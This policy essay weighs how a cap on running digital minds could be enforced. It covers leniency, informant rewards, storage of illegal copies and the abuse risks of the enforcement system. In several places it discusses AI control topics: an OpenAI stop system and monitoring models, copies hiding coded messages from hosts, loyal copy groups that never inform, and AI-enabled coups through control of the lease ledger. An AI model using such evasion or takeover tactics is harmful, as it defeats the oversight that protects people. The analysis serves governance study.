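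Overcoming Bias concludes that it would be safer to let wages fall almost to subsistence, because slavery would then hardly pay. Some simple arithmetic supports this only in part. Suppose that $50,000 buys eight hours of work a day from a free mind that rests for the other sixteen. A slaveholder can restart a rested copy every eight hours and get three shifts a day from the same hardware, for a gain of

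3 × 50,000 − 5,000 = $145,000

Without a cap, pay might fall to $5,000, the cost of running a free mind. Three shifts would then earn the slaveholder $15,000, still leaving a gain of $10,000. That gain would be about 93 per cent smaller than with a cap, and it would disappear only if free minds accepted the same short lives, as Hanson thinks most would.

The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) doubts that low wages would protect emulations. He predicts that a large majority would effectively be slaves unless morality or law prevented it. Employers would choose docile people to copy, run a few dozen copies under life-or-death pressure to see how much they could achieve, and then demand the same from all the others under threat of severe pain. He thinks human voters would do little about it because people feel little sympathy for anything that is not human. Caplan does not think that emulations would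 be conscious, so he finds this future attractive. One reader, Peter McCluskey, replied that supervision would be difficult, since fast emulations would live through three or four years between an owner's daily checks. That might weaken a human owner's control, but not if the owner used other emulations as overseers.

Hanson and Caplan describe different dangers. Low wages reduce the profit from stealing a mind that could otherwise work freely, but they don't protect a mind whose owner may legally hurt it or whose captor enjoys cruelty. Only rules about how hosts treat minds, enforced by inspections, can protect those minds.

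### Whether a cap makes abuse worse

Prohibition shows how a ban can make an illegal product more dangerous. Bootleggers redistilled industrial alcohol, so the government ordered manufacturers to add more methanol, a poison that is nearly impossible to remove, and people died from drinking the result. Jacks and colleagues find that when a city allowed alcohol again, its death rate from accidents other than car crashes fell by 11.6 per cent, or about 3,277 deaths a year across the cities they studied, which they attribute to safer drink. But their earlier work found that infant deaths rose by 2.4 per 1,000 births in counties that ended the ban, and they conclude that repeal probably did more harm than good to public health in the short run.

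A cap could have the same mixed effect. An illegal mind has no contract that a court will enforce and no lawful host to move to, and it may fear that asking for help will end its life. These conditions are probably worse than a lawful mind's. On the other hand, there may be far fewer minds to abuse. Suppose that 100 million minds would run without a cap and that hosts would abuse 1 per cent of them, or 1 million. Under a cap, there might be 10 million lawful minds, with 100,000 victims at the same rate, and 2 million illegal ones. The cap would then increase the number of victims only if hosts abused more than 45 per cent of the illegal minds:

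(1,000,000 − 100,000) ÷ 2,000,000 = 45 per cent

The rate of abuse matters as much as the number of minds. If registries and inspections reduced abuse to 0.1 per cent in a society without a cap, its 100 million minds would include only 100,000 victims, as many as there are among the capped society's lawful minds alone. The claim that abuse would be easier without controls therefore supports inspections, but it does not show that a society needs a tight cap. A tight cap can make inspection harder, because a family secretly running a copy of a relative has to hide from the same inspectors as a torturer. If only mistreatment were illegal, the family could register the copy, and inspectors could spend more time on those who still hid.

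### What to do with an illegal copy

When inspectors find an illegal copy, the cap seems to require them to stop it. Deleting it would punish a mind that may never have agreed to being created, and would give every other illegal mind a reason to help its host hide. Saving the copy and pausing it would be much kinder. Stored files do not count towards the cap, and the copy would feel nothing while paused and could resume when a place became free. If inspectors found a million copies and 100,000 places a year were available for them, the last copy would wait ten years.

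The authority could instead let the copies keep running, perhaps on the confiscated computers. This is the obvious choice for a kidnapped copy, since the mind did not choose to break the law and the kidnapper has lost both the worker and the hardware. It is riskier when a mind has copied itself on purpose, because if every illegal copy received a permanent place, minds that wanted more copies could make them and wait to be caught. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies from illegal mass replication might have less political power than similar minds created lawfully, to reduce the incentive to make them. For example, the copies might all share one vote. That would stop a politician from using copies to create a majority, but it would not stop a digital lawyer from copying herself to earn more wages, so such copies should probably wait in storage for a lawful place.

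## Self-reporting, amnesty and rewards for informants

A hidden site with 100 accelerators may look like any other shipping container from outside. The people who sold the chips, wired the container or repair its cooling may know things that satellite images and electricity records do not show. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work for agreements on AI, partly because people can confirm many kinds of claim.

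If each person who knows about a site has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, and 20 people know, the chance that at least one of them reports it is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33 per cent

With three people, the chance of detection is about 6 per cent. By Becker's rule, deterring a host that gains $45,000 a year takes a penalty of $4.5 million if the chance of detection is 1 per cent, but about $135,000 if it is 33 per cent.

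The hardware for an emulation probably needs a staff to run it, but a host can run an artificial mind on one server without telling anyone. Even then, the host knows about the offence, and the copy may know too.

### The price of a confession

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how lightly the law can treat offenders who confess. If the chance of detection is p and the penalty is s, an offender who stays silent expects to lose p × s. The law can therefore charge a confessor

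r = p × s

without making the offence any more attractive. For a host with a 1 per cent chance of paying $4.5 million, the fee is $45,000. A slightly lower fee would make confession the better choice.

The authority saves money because it does not have to search for people who have confessed. Imagine 10,000 hosts, of which 2,000 run illegal copies. The authority inspects 1 per cent of all hosts each year, at $200,000 an inspection. If all 2,000 offenders confess, it can leave them out and save

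2,000 × 0.01 × 200,000 = $4 million

It also learns about all 2,000 offences, whereas its inspections would have found about 20. For enforcing a cap, this information matters more than the money, because an illegal copy keeps running until somebody stops it.

The rule also helps with hosts that cannot pay large fines. Suppose a host owns $500,000 and would find the prison term for illegal copying as bad as losing another $4 million. For this host, the full penalty is equivalent to losing $4.5 million, so the fee is again $45,000, which it can pay. The threat of prison leads the host to confess, and hosts that confess pay the fee instead of going to prison.

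The fee for confessing should rise as the authority gathers evidence. Otherwise, hosts would wait until inspectors were close and then confess at the lower, early fee. Once inspectors have found an unexplained power cable and have a 60 per cent chance of convicting the host, the fee should be $2.7 million.

How much a confession saves the authority depends on how it looks for offenders. If it already knows that somebody has stolen a mind file, the thief's confession ends the investigation. But Kaplow and Shavell point out that confessions may save nothing where officers watch everyone from a fixed post, as police do at a roadside. Routine checks at registered data centres are similar, because auditors must make them whether or not some hosts confess.

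Kaplow and Shavell also ask why so many real offenders stay silent. One reason, they think, is that the discount for confessing is often too small. If the chance of detection is 1 per cent, the discount should be 99 per cent. Other offenders underestimate the risk, and some know that they are unusually hard to catch. Those who are hard to catch are the main problem for a cap. A host with a 0.1 per cent chance of discovery expects to lose only $4,500 by staying silent, so it will not pay $45,000 to confess. A fee low enough to persuade it would be too low to deter everyone else. Most confessions will therefore come from hosts that the authority had a fair chance of catching anyway.

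A large discount is also hard to defend if the host tortured the copy. The law could discount only the penalty for copying and punish the cruelty in full, but then cruel hosts would have little reason to confess.

### What happened when cartels could confess safely

The best evidence on confession comes from cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. The US Department of Justice used to decide case by case whether a company that confessed would escape prosecution. By its own account, that policy attracted few applicants and did not expose a single international cartel. In 1993, the department made amnesty automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation began. In *Detecting And Deterring Cartel Activity Through An Effective Leniency Program*, Hammond (2000) reported that over the previous five years the new policy had cracked more international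 cartels than all the department's search warrants, secret recordings and FBI interrogations. Hammond ran the department's criminal cases against cartels, so this assessment is not neutral.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tested the policy with a model of cartel behaviour. If leniency exposes existing cartels, discoveries should jump when it begins. If it also discourages new ones, discoveries should later fall below their old level because fewer cartels are left to find. Miller applied the model to every cartel indictment and similar charge that the department issued over 20 years, and the results fit both predictions. But this comparison cannot rule out the possibility that other changes at about the same time caused the pattern. Research on the European Union's programme also gives less clear support for deterrence.

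Applications have since declined. In *The future of leniency programmes*, a paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Lapenta (2023) reports that they fell by 58 per cent in member countries between 2015 and 2021. Lapenta considers several causes, including lawsuits from customers after a confession, and thinks that no single one explains the fall. Another possible cause, which could also affect a cap, is that an authority that gets most of its cases from confessions may cut back its own searches, making the remaining offenders feel safer. Between 2006 and 2017, all but two of the European Commission's cartel cases began with a company seeking immunity.

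Under Kaplow and Shavell's formula, if fewer searches reduced a host's chance of detection from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, the fee for confessing would have to fall from $45,000 to $9,000. The expected penalty for staying silent would also be no more than $9,000, so hosts would have less reason to obey the cap. The authority therefore has to keep searching even when confessions bring in most of its cases.

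Leniency works against cartels partly because each member fears that another will confess first. Many illegal hosts don't have this fear because they run a single server without partners. Leniency should work better when several offenders depend on each other, such as a thief who takes the mind file, a dealer who diverts the chips, a host who runs the copy, and a firm that resells its work. If the first to confess goes free, each has a reason to confess before the others do.

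### Paying people who know

Governments can also pay informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. In 2023, one informant received $279 million. *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, credits the programme with helping to generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade. That total does not show how many of the frauds the SEC would have found anyway.

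The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has a similar programme. In 2012, it paid $104 million to Bradley Birkenfeld, a former banker who had revealed how the Swiss bank UBS helped Americans hide money. Birkenfeld had spent more than two years in prison for his part in the scheme. The people with the best information have often helped to commit the offence, and imprisoning one informant may well discourage others from coming forward.

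Rewards for reporting unlicensed business software are the closest precedent, since the offence is also running more copies than a licence allows. The software trade association BSA has offered up to $1 million for such reports in the United States since 2007, though informants get close to that only when their reports lead to the largest settlements. A technician can compare the licences a company owns with the programs on its machines, much as a data centre technician could compare leases with running minds. No good evidence shows how much the rewards reduced copying, and by BSA's own figures, a lot of unlicensed software was still in use a decade later.

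Congress is considering rewards for people who report chip smuggling. Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* records that the Senate passed the bill on 20 May 2026 and that it was still pending in the House of Representatives in June. According to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), informants would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that the government collects. Lawfare notes that several smuggling cases in 2024 reportedly involved shipments worth more than $100 million each. If the penalty matched the value of a $100 million shipment, the informant would receive $10 million to $30 million. Lawfare also describes a case in which outside analysts alerted TSMC, which told the US authorities, but millions of chips had already gone to China by then, and an insider might have raised the alarm sooner.

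A share of the penalty is worth little if the host has no money, but the authority could pay informants from the sale of confiscated computers. At $25,000 for each H100, the 1,560 chips that hold one of Hanson's uploads would sell for $39 million, and a tenth of that is $3.9 million. A tenth of the value of an eight-chip server is only $20,000, which is not much for someone risking a job. The state would have to add its own money to get reports about small sites.

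Large rewards also tempt people to create offences to report. An employee could start an illegal copy on the company's server at almost no cost and then report it. The law should bar rewards for anyone who helped start the copies they report.

### Amnesties that come round again

In 2009, soon after the UBS case became public, the IRS offered to let Americans with secret foreign accounts avoid prosecution by paying their back taxes, interest and a penalty of 20 per cent of the highest balance. It repeated the offer with a penalty of 25 per cent in 2011 and 27.5 per cent in 2012, so people who had waited paid more. When it closed the programme in 2018, it reported that more than 56,000 taxpayers had come forward and paid $11.1 billion. About 18,000 came forward in 2011, but only 600 in 2017.

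Italy's amnesties were much cheaper for participants. In 2001, Italians could legalise hidden foreign assets by paying 2.5 per cent of their value instead of the tax they owed. In 2009, they could do so again for 5 per cent. The repeat gave people who had ignored the first offer reason to think another might come.

That expectation weakens deterrence. Take again the host whose expected penalty of $45,000 exactly cancels its gain. If it thinks there is an even chance of an amnesty that will clear the year's offence for $10,000, its expected cost falls to

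0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 45,000 = $27,500

and an illegal copy now earns an average profit of $17,500 a year. A permanent offer at Kaplow and Shavell's fee does not have this effect, because confessing costs as much as staying silent.

There is a good case for one amnesty when a cap begins. It would have few drawbacks, since copies that started earlier broke no law. But if the government announces the amnesty in advance, hosts will rush to make copies that qualify, so it should cover only copies that were running before the announcement.

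### What happens to the copy that confession exposes

After a host confesses and its penalty is set, the authority must still decide what to do with the mind that exceeds the cap. If the authority deletes such minds, even their friends will help to hide them. A woman who learns that a stolen copy of her brother is working in a warehouse, for example, will not call an inspector who would kill him.

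Full legal standing creates the opposite problem. If a host could confess, pay $45,000 and keep the copy under a permanent lease, it would recover the fee within a year and profit every year after that, so it would make more copies and report them all. The host therefore has to give up control of the copy, and a place under the cap has to be found for it.

| Treatment of the copy | Effect on the cap | Effect on reporting |
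|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Holds | The copy and its friends hide it |
| Give it full standing | Grows with every discovery | Hosts copy in order to confess |
| Pause it in storage | Holds | Depends on trust that it will run again |
| Run it slowly | One instance over the cap | Slightly better than storage |
| Charge it to the offender's quota | Holds | Good for the copy, costly for the host |
| Let it run with limited political power | Grows | Good for the copy; illegal workers still pay |

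A copy in storage has to trust the authority to restart it, while a slowed mind can at least notice a broken promise. At a hundredth of human speed, it would experience a ten-year wait as about 37 days. But it would still count as one running instance, and an hour's conversation with its lawyer would take 100 hours.

Charging illegal copies to the offender's quota works well against licensed hosts. If a host with 100 places has five illegal copies, the authority can move the copies to other hosts and transfer five of its places with them. The total number of places stays the same, and the offender loses $225,000 a year in profit. If all 100 places are in use, the authority should wait for five to become vacant, because taking them immediately would mean pausing five lawful minds. A hidden host has no quota to lose, so its copies would have to wait in storage. If a mind copied itself, the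 authority could charge the copies to its family's quota.

Bostrom and Shulman propose limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies without lowering their moral status. They hold that two minds that differ only in how they came into existence have the same status, but think practical reasons can still justify treating them differently in law. An illegal copy with only a shared vote could therefore have the same right not to suffer as any other mind. Illegal copies would still be profitable as workers, so the authority would also have to count them against a quota or store them.

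### China's unregistered children

China faced a human version of this problem under its one-child policy, when many parents had children that the law did not allow. Unlike digital minds, these children could not be put in storage. China Daily (2015) reported that about 13 million people, 1 per cent of the population, had no household registration, or *hukou*, and that parents often avoided registering a child to escape a fine. The 13 million also included orphans, homeless people and people who had lost their papers.

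Without a *hukou* (household registration), a person could not get public schooling or medical insurance. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Treatment of "illegal" or "black" children born outside the family planning policy* cites reports that many local governments withheld registration to make parents pay the fine for an unauthorized birth. The fine for a Beijing family was around 400,000 yuan (roughly $60,000). Children suffered for their parents' offence, and parents had a strong reason to hide them.

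The government changed course in December 2015. *State Council urges registration of 'hukou-less' citizens* (China's National Health Commission, 2016) describes a January 2016 order that banned officials from setting any preconditions for registration. China's State Council (2016) reported that police registered about 746,000 people in the first five months of 2016. By the end of the year, according to Xinhua (2017), the total was more than 1.43 million, about 11 per cent of the estimated 13 million.

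One reason more people did not register may be that several provinces still charged the fine, even though they no longer required payment before registration. Registering a child still meant admitting to a violation, and parents could not be sure how much they would have to pay. The Canadian board cites reports that families in Guangdong could register a child first but still had to pay later or risk a court case. In Jiangxi, officials had made a similar promise in 2014 and then forced some families who registered to pay.

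An authority that wants to find illegal copies should likewise protect each copy whether or not its host has paid, and state the host's fee in advance. But a government that kept its cap on digital minds could not give every discovered copy a permanent place as safely as China could forgive people for exceeding its birth limit. China was relaxing that limit at the same time, allowing all couples two children from January 2016. Hosts could also respond to leniency by making more copies far faster than parents can have more children.

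### Whether a copy can report its host

An illegal copy may be the only witness to the offence, but it may not know that it is illegal. Its host can show it a false lease and a false copy of the public ledger. Even if it suspects the truth, it cannot call for help when the host controls its network connection.

Lawful minds could have a protected channel for reporting their own mistreatment, or an illegal copy they had noticed on the same site. Each lease renewal could carry one encrypted bit that meant "alarm" or "no alarm". The host could not read the bit, and could not block it without also blocking the renewal.

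*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) suggests a similar restriction for teams of emulations that monitor a treaty. Each member could alert the outside world independently, but only through short, public messages, so that nobody could send secrets in code. A public alarm would endanger a victim, however, because the host would see it too.

An illegal copy runs on altered software that has no such alarm, so it might hide a message in its work instead. A family of digital lawyers, for example, could agree on an odd phrase that any stolen copy would put into its contracts, and then watch for it. But the host can test the copy by offering it a fake chance to call for help. If the copy takes the chance, the host can delete it and restart it from an earlier save with a different story, repeating this until the copy stays quiet. If 99 out of 100 apparent chances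 are fake, a copy that takes one at random has a 1 per cent chance of reaching anybody.

It is therefore safer for inspectors to go to the copy than to wait for it to contact them. They should move it to another host before they question it, and guarantee that it will survive no matter what it tells them. They could also offer it a place under the cap, but only if they take that place from the offender. If the place came from the general total, families could make illegal copies just so the copies could report them and receive places.

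### Loyal groups that produce no informants

All these offers depend on somebody in the group wanting something for themselves. Shulman's paper describes "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could check one emulation's loyalties through psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of its software, then copy it so that every new member starts with the same loyalties. Members could agree to be deleted after a short period of work, before experience changed their values, and fresh copies of the same saved version would replace them.

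Leniency would not start a race among these copies, because none of them would put its own safety above the group. Nor would a larger group be more likely to leak. If each of 1,000 independent people had a 0.1 per cent chance of informing, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 per cent

But if one copy of a mind would stay silent in a given situation, the others probably would too, so the chance that at least one of them informs might be little more than 0.1 per cent.

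Hanson doubts that loyalty on this scale would be easy to maintain. In his blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, he points out that teams and firms share values much more than nations do, and argues that detecting and removing differences in values may take a lot of resources. A group that keeps returning to one saved mind also loses what its copies learn in different jobs. To compete, it may have to let some copies live longer and specialise. Those copies could develop interests of their own, so an authority should direct its offers at them.

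Hanson accepts, though, that copies of the same highly trained worker will find it easier to agree on values. That is enough to cause trouble for a cap, because ten copies on a hidden server need only be loyal to one another. The authority would have to rely on reports from outsiders, such as the dealer who sold the server or a rival law firm losing clients to impossibly low prices. If the copies already own their hardware and sell nothing, there may be no outsider who knows about them.

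## What the enforcement system could do to the minds it controls

An authority that can find hidden copies and let leases run out can also use these tools against minds that have broken no law. A government can silence a critic who is a digital mind just by not renewing her lease, whereas it would have to send somebody to arrest a human critic.

### Five powers and the tools behind them

| Power over a mind | Tool of enforcement that provides it |
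|---|---|
| Stop it | Leases and chip licences, which run out unless the authority renews them |
| Refuse to restart it | The key to its encrypted file, which only the authority can release |
| Read it | Inspectors with full access, and the list of approved runtimes |
| Locate it | The ledger, the chip registry and location checks |
| Decide whether it may copy itself | The limited number of places under the cap |

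The power to read a mind's thoughts is easy to overlook. Whoever controls the list of approved runtimes could add a version that sends those thoughts to the police, and every report from the chip would still be valid.

If a digital mind is a suspect, an official who has its file and key can also start a private copy, question it, delete it, and then question a new copy using what the first one revealed. Bostrom and Shulman warn that experiments on exact copies could expose a mind's psychological weaknesses, and that an attack perfected on one copy could then work on the whole family of copies.

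A mind that loses its lease feels nothing, so suspension may seem kinder than prison. But a prison sentence usually has an end, and the suspended mind's friends carry on without it. If they run at 1,000 times human speed, a week's suspension costs it 19 years of their company:

7 × 1,000 ÷ 365 ≈ 19

If the authority never renews the lease, suspension differs from death only in that somebody could still reverse it. Suspension also takes far fewer staff than imprisonment. At one guard for every five prisoners, a government that wanted to imprison a million people would need 200,000 guards, some of whom might refuse. It could suspend a million minds with a few people who can change the ledger.

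### A working stop button

OpenAI now has the first of these powers over its own research models. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output. The system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the mechanism. Monitoring software sends Control Room the job's number. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The delay comes from a cache that briefly stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would live through nearly ten hours in 35 seconds, compared with 42 days under a one-hour lease.

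Control Room covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models. If it fails, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, every job it covers has to wait until it is working again. OpenAI is stopping its own jobs, so this is a precedent only for the technology. An authority enforcing a cap would need the same control over other people's computers.

OpenAI also uses monitoring models to check the reasoning and actions of its models in training, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that monitoring now extends to most internal and external uses. If the overhead reported in Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* applied to digital minds, reading the thoughts of 10 million one-chip minds would take about 2 million more chips. The 2018 prototype ledger renewed a lease in less than a millisecond. Counting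 minds therefore takes far less computation than reading them, and an authority that wants to read them all should have to explain why a count is not enough.

### The case for watching private computers

Bostrom and Shulman hold that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including by monitoring privately owned computers. Their main reason is that a host could imprison, torture or kill a digital mind without anyone outside noticing. An abused child may scream or have bruises that a teacher sees, but a digital victim has no similar way to alert others if its host controls the network connection. An authority that waits for a complaint may therefore never get one.

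They also give other reasons. A family of copies may earn its living from the skills stored in its file, and a state whose wealth consists largely of such files could lose it in a single theft. Some AI systems may temporarily be dangerous enough to need close surveillance. Once most citizens live and work inside computers, laws on wages, workplace safety, gambling and drugs may have to apply there too.

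That last reason could expand the inspectors' job from counting minds to policing their gambling. Inspectors would also be allowed to enter more computers as minds need less hardware. An emulation that needs 1,560 accelerators can run only at a fairly large site, but if an artificial mind fits on a home computer, the duty to govern "any hardware" covers every home. Inspecting a warehouse full of servers is much easier to justify than inspecting ten million laptops, even though any one of the laptops could hold a victim.

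### The dispute over trusted computing

Computer scientists argued about much of this more than twenty years ago, when Microsoft, Intel, IBM and other companies planned to build attestation into ordinary personal computers. The Free Software Foundation called the companies' "trusted computing" plan "treacherous computing". In his 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, the foundation's president, Richard Stallman, asked whose orders a computer should obey. He warned that a company or a government could block a document it disliked by posting new rules that made every computer refuse to open it.

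Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003) that whoever controlled the trusted computing system would gain a huge amount of power, as if everyone had to use the same bank. He expected censorship to expand in steps. Police would first get an order against a pornographic picture of a child. Litigants would then get orders against documents they disliked, and a dictator's secret police could eventually delete everything a dissident had created on the system, including her children's birthday cards. Owners could switch the system off, but the chip would then not release the keys to their files.

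A system that enforces a cap could let secret police delete a dissident who is a digital mind. She could not switch the system off, because she cannot run without the key.

An IBM employee replied in *tcpa rebuttal* that it was absurd to condemn trusted computing because somebody could use it to run a bad application. He compared this to governments' attempts to ban encryption because terrorists can use it. This is a fair defence of a tool that people may decline to use, but a cap would make attestation compulsory for every lawful mind.

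Much of what Anderson feared has not happened. Windows 11 requires a security chip of this kind, but PC owners mostly use it to protect their own passwords and files. In 2023, Google proposed letting websites require attestation from web browsers, then dropped the plan within months after protests. But a mind that needs a lease can get it from only one place, while PC owners could switch to other products and companies wanted to keep them as customers.

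Schoen's *Trusted Computing* (2003), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, proposed a remedy called "owner override". An owner who was physically at the computer could tell the chip to sign a false report about the computer's software. A virus could not do this, so attestation would still expose changes made without the owner's knowledge. But a bank or software company could never be sure what the owner had chosen to run, so it could not punish the owner for it. Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* agreed that this would remove most of the harm and keep most of the security. Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override* said that the companies resisted the idea.

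Schoen accepted that, with the override, nobody could rely on software running on an untrustworthy owner's computer. Players could still cheat in online games, for instance. The override would make a cap unenforceable, because any host could report one lawful mind while running a thousand.

The override would also strengthen a host against the authority without protecting a mind from a host that mistreats it. The owner of a personal computer is usually the person who uses it, but a digital mind normally runs on somebody else's machine. Boing Boing's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing*, a talk by the writer Cory Doctorow, compares two designs for a security chip. Under "lockdown", the chip accepts only a fixed list of keys, and under "certainty", the owner chooses them. Doctorow then asks what owners owe to people who use their computers.

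The alternative is a law against abusing attestation. In a discussion published by Stanford CIS (2003), the legal scholar Stefan Bechtold compared such a law with the override and could not decide between them. He noted that a company may easily disguise an attack on its competitors as a security measure. A government could do the same with an attack on its critics. But an override would make a cap unenforceable, so the minds under the cap would have to depend on the law and on limits to the authority's own powers.

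### Governments that nobody can remove

In a 2008 essay, *The Totalitarian Threat*, Bryan Caplan asked why the worst dictatorships of the twentieth century had not lasted longer. One reason was that Stalin and Mao died and their successors relaxed the system. Another was that people could compare their lives with those in freer countries. Caplan feared that new technology would solve the problem of succession, and that a world government would leave no freer countries for comparison. He guessed at a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

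An emulated dictator would not age, and could replace a doubting minister with a copy saved before the doubts began. Bostrom and Shulman warn that the technology could make despots more totalitarian and harder to overthrow. A successful cap would add to this danger because it works best if every country enforces it, and an agreement that stops every country from hosting excess copies may also deprive dissidents of their last refuge.

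People attempting a coup would also have an obvious reason to seize the enforcement system. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 study by Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought, notes that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers and officials can stop a coup by refusing to take part, but AI systems could replace them. The study focuses on AI systems that are openly or secretly loyal to a leader, and on small groups with sole access to the most capable systems.

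Control of the ledger would give plotters another method. Suppose that 10 million minds are running, each with a vote, and 4 million of them support the government. Officials suspend 2 million opponents and give their places to copies of a loyal supporter. The government now wins by 6 million votes to 4 million, and the cap still holds because there are still 10 million minds. At 85 starts a second, the rate of the 2018 prototype, starting the new copies would take about six and a half hours:

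2,000,000 ÷ 85 ≈ 23,500 seconds

Bostrom and Shulman make a similar point about war. An army that massacres a human population destroys the country's production, but an attacker that replaces a digital population and leaves the hardware intact can take over that production. They recommend that nobody build autonomous AI police or armies except under the joint control of several parts of society, a protection the ledger of leases also needs.

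### How much surveillance one violation can justify

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that discovers it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. If one person in a million wanted to use one, that would be about 8,000 people today. Arresting them after they attacked would be too late, so a society could survive only if it could watch nearly everyone and intervene beforehand. Bostrom describes a tag with cameras and microphones that everyone wears around the neck. He does not recommend introducing the tag now, and he acknowledges that such surveillance could help despots.

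In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object that a small, unrepresentative group has shaped the study of such catastrophes, and they want more democratic control over what is done about them. Caplan's essay is older than Bostrom's paper but answers it more directly. Caplan warns that a world government meant to protect against other disasters could become a disaster itself.

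Bostrom's argument depends on how much damage a single violation can do. Stopping 99 per cent of bombers is not enough if one hidden bomb can destroy a city, but stopping 99 per cent of illegal copies is probably enough for a cap that protects wages and elections. The argument therefore supports intense surveillance only in special cases, such as a dangerous mind that could copy itself across many hidden computers. Torture is a harder case because every victim matters. Even so, an authority can ask how many more victims it would find by watching another million homes, and whether finding them justifies letting a future government watch those homes too.

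### Splitting the keys

One protection against a coup is to divide the authority's signing key. Cryptographers can split a key into seven shares so that any five holders can sign an order together and any four can do nothing with theirs. The holders might include a court, an opposition party and a body that the minds elect. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least five are is

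21 × 0.1^5 × 0.9^2 + 7 × 0.1^6 × 0.9 + 0.1^7 ≈ 0.018 per cent

or about one in 5,700.

Renewing a lease should not require five signatures, because three holders could then suspend the whole population by refusing to sign. Any three holders should be able to renew an existing lease, so that at least five have to refuse before a mind stops. Starting a new mind or approving a new runtime should still take five signatures. The lower threshold for renewals would weaken enforcement, because three corrupt holders could keep a revoked mind running, although they could not add another. An order to stop a dangerous mind would also have to wait for five holders to agree.

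A president who appoints all seven holders can defeat the scheme, since their loyalties would no longer be independent. A chip maker could also defeat it by certifying a false chip. Gloria Z suggests involving more keys to spread trust over more parties. For example, the authority could demand matching reports from chips made in two rival countries. A single government could not forge both reports, though computers would cost more.

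### Publishing the records without the names

Splitting the key makes abuse harder, but outsiders also need to see how its holders use it. The authority could publish a log of every suspension, every new place and every approved runtime. Each entry would contain a hash of the previous one, so anyone who had saved a recent hash could tell if somebody later altered the record. Gloria Z recommends public logs of software releases because they make it harder to give one user a secretly altered version. If enclaves accepted only runtimes in the log, police who approved a special one to spy on one dissident would leave evidence.

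The log could also warn an illegal host that inspectors were coming. Delaying the entries by 30 days would solve this, but it would also give plotters 30 days of secrecy. The log only provides evidence, so it would not stop a government that no longer cares about courts and voters from suspending its opponents openly. A suspended mind cannot check the log, so each mind should name someone outside to check it on its behalf.

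The log should not reveal where each mind is running. The authority could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has issued no more than 10 million leases without revealing who holds them. Such proofs are very slow for AI models, but this one would only have to add up ledger entries. Keeping locations out of the log would stop a stalker, or a secret policeman without access to the ledger, from following a mind between computers. However, inspectors could no longer look up which minds belong at a suspicious site, so they would have to ask each enclave to prove that it held a valid lease. A host that had broken its enclaves could still run copies that never entered the ledger.

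A proof of only the total number of running instances would also fail to show whether 2 million opponents had been replaced with 2 million loyal copies. The proof should therefore include the number of suspensions and the largest number of places that any one family holds.

OpenAI's *pacing our model development*, from August 2026, previews a similar way to limit what inspectors learn. The system checks customers' data for serious abuse without letting staff see it, then discards the data and keeps only narrowly defined signals. This protects people only as long as the definition stays narrow, and a government that could secretly change it might add criticism of the government to the signals the system keeps. Publishing the definition in the log would help. Gloria Z points out that outsiders could also use attestation to check that a government is not misusing AI for surveillance.

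### Pauses, appeals and expiry dates

The authority should have no command that deletes a mind. When a lease runs out or the ledger fails, the runtime should save the mind and pause it, so that somebody can correct the mistake. Storage would cost little, since one of Hanson's uploads fits on five hard drives. The rule would also counter the economic pressure that Shulman and Bostrom think could lead owners to erase obsolete minds very often and immediately replace them with newer ones. They suggest that dying young is an especially large deprivation for a mind that could have lived a long time. A host could still wipe its drives, so each mind should keep a second encrypted copy with someone it trusts, even though this gives thieves another copy to steal.

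Control Room's rule of pausing everything after a failure suits a company guarding against its own models, but in a society of digital minds, an enemy could suspend everybody by disabling the ledger for longer than one lease. A one-day grace period would give engineers time to repair the ledger. However, a cruel host could cut its own network connection to claim the same grace period, and a victim running at 1,000 times human speed would suffer for another 2.7 years of subjective time.

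A government could also leave its opponents paused forever and truthfully say that it had deleted nobody. To prevent this, every suspension needs a time limit and review by a judge. A hearing before the suspension would be fairer, but it would give the host time to copy the mind's file. The authority could forbid the host to copy or move the file until the judge decides, which would restrain any host that had not broken its enclaves. If the case concerned the host's cruelty, the authority should first move the mind to another host, where it could keep running.

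In an emergency, such as a mind breaking into other computers, the authority would have to suspend the mind before a judge reviewed the order. The mind could resume after 24 hours unless a judge had confirmed the order. Officials might evade this limit by calling every case an emergency, or by suspending the mind again as soon as it resumed. They might also pressure the judges, since a judge who is a digital mind needs a lease too.

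Expiry dates don't always stop temporary powers from becoming permanent. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress passed new surveillance powers and set many of them to expire at the end of 2005, but it made most of those permanent in 2006. It kept renewing the few that remained temporary, apart from a lapse of about a day in 2015, until they expired in March 2020.

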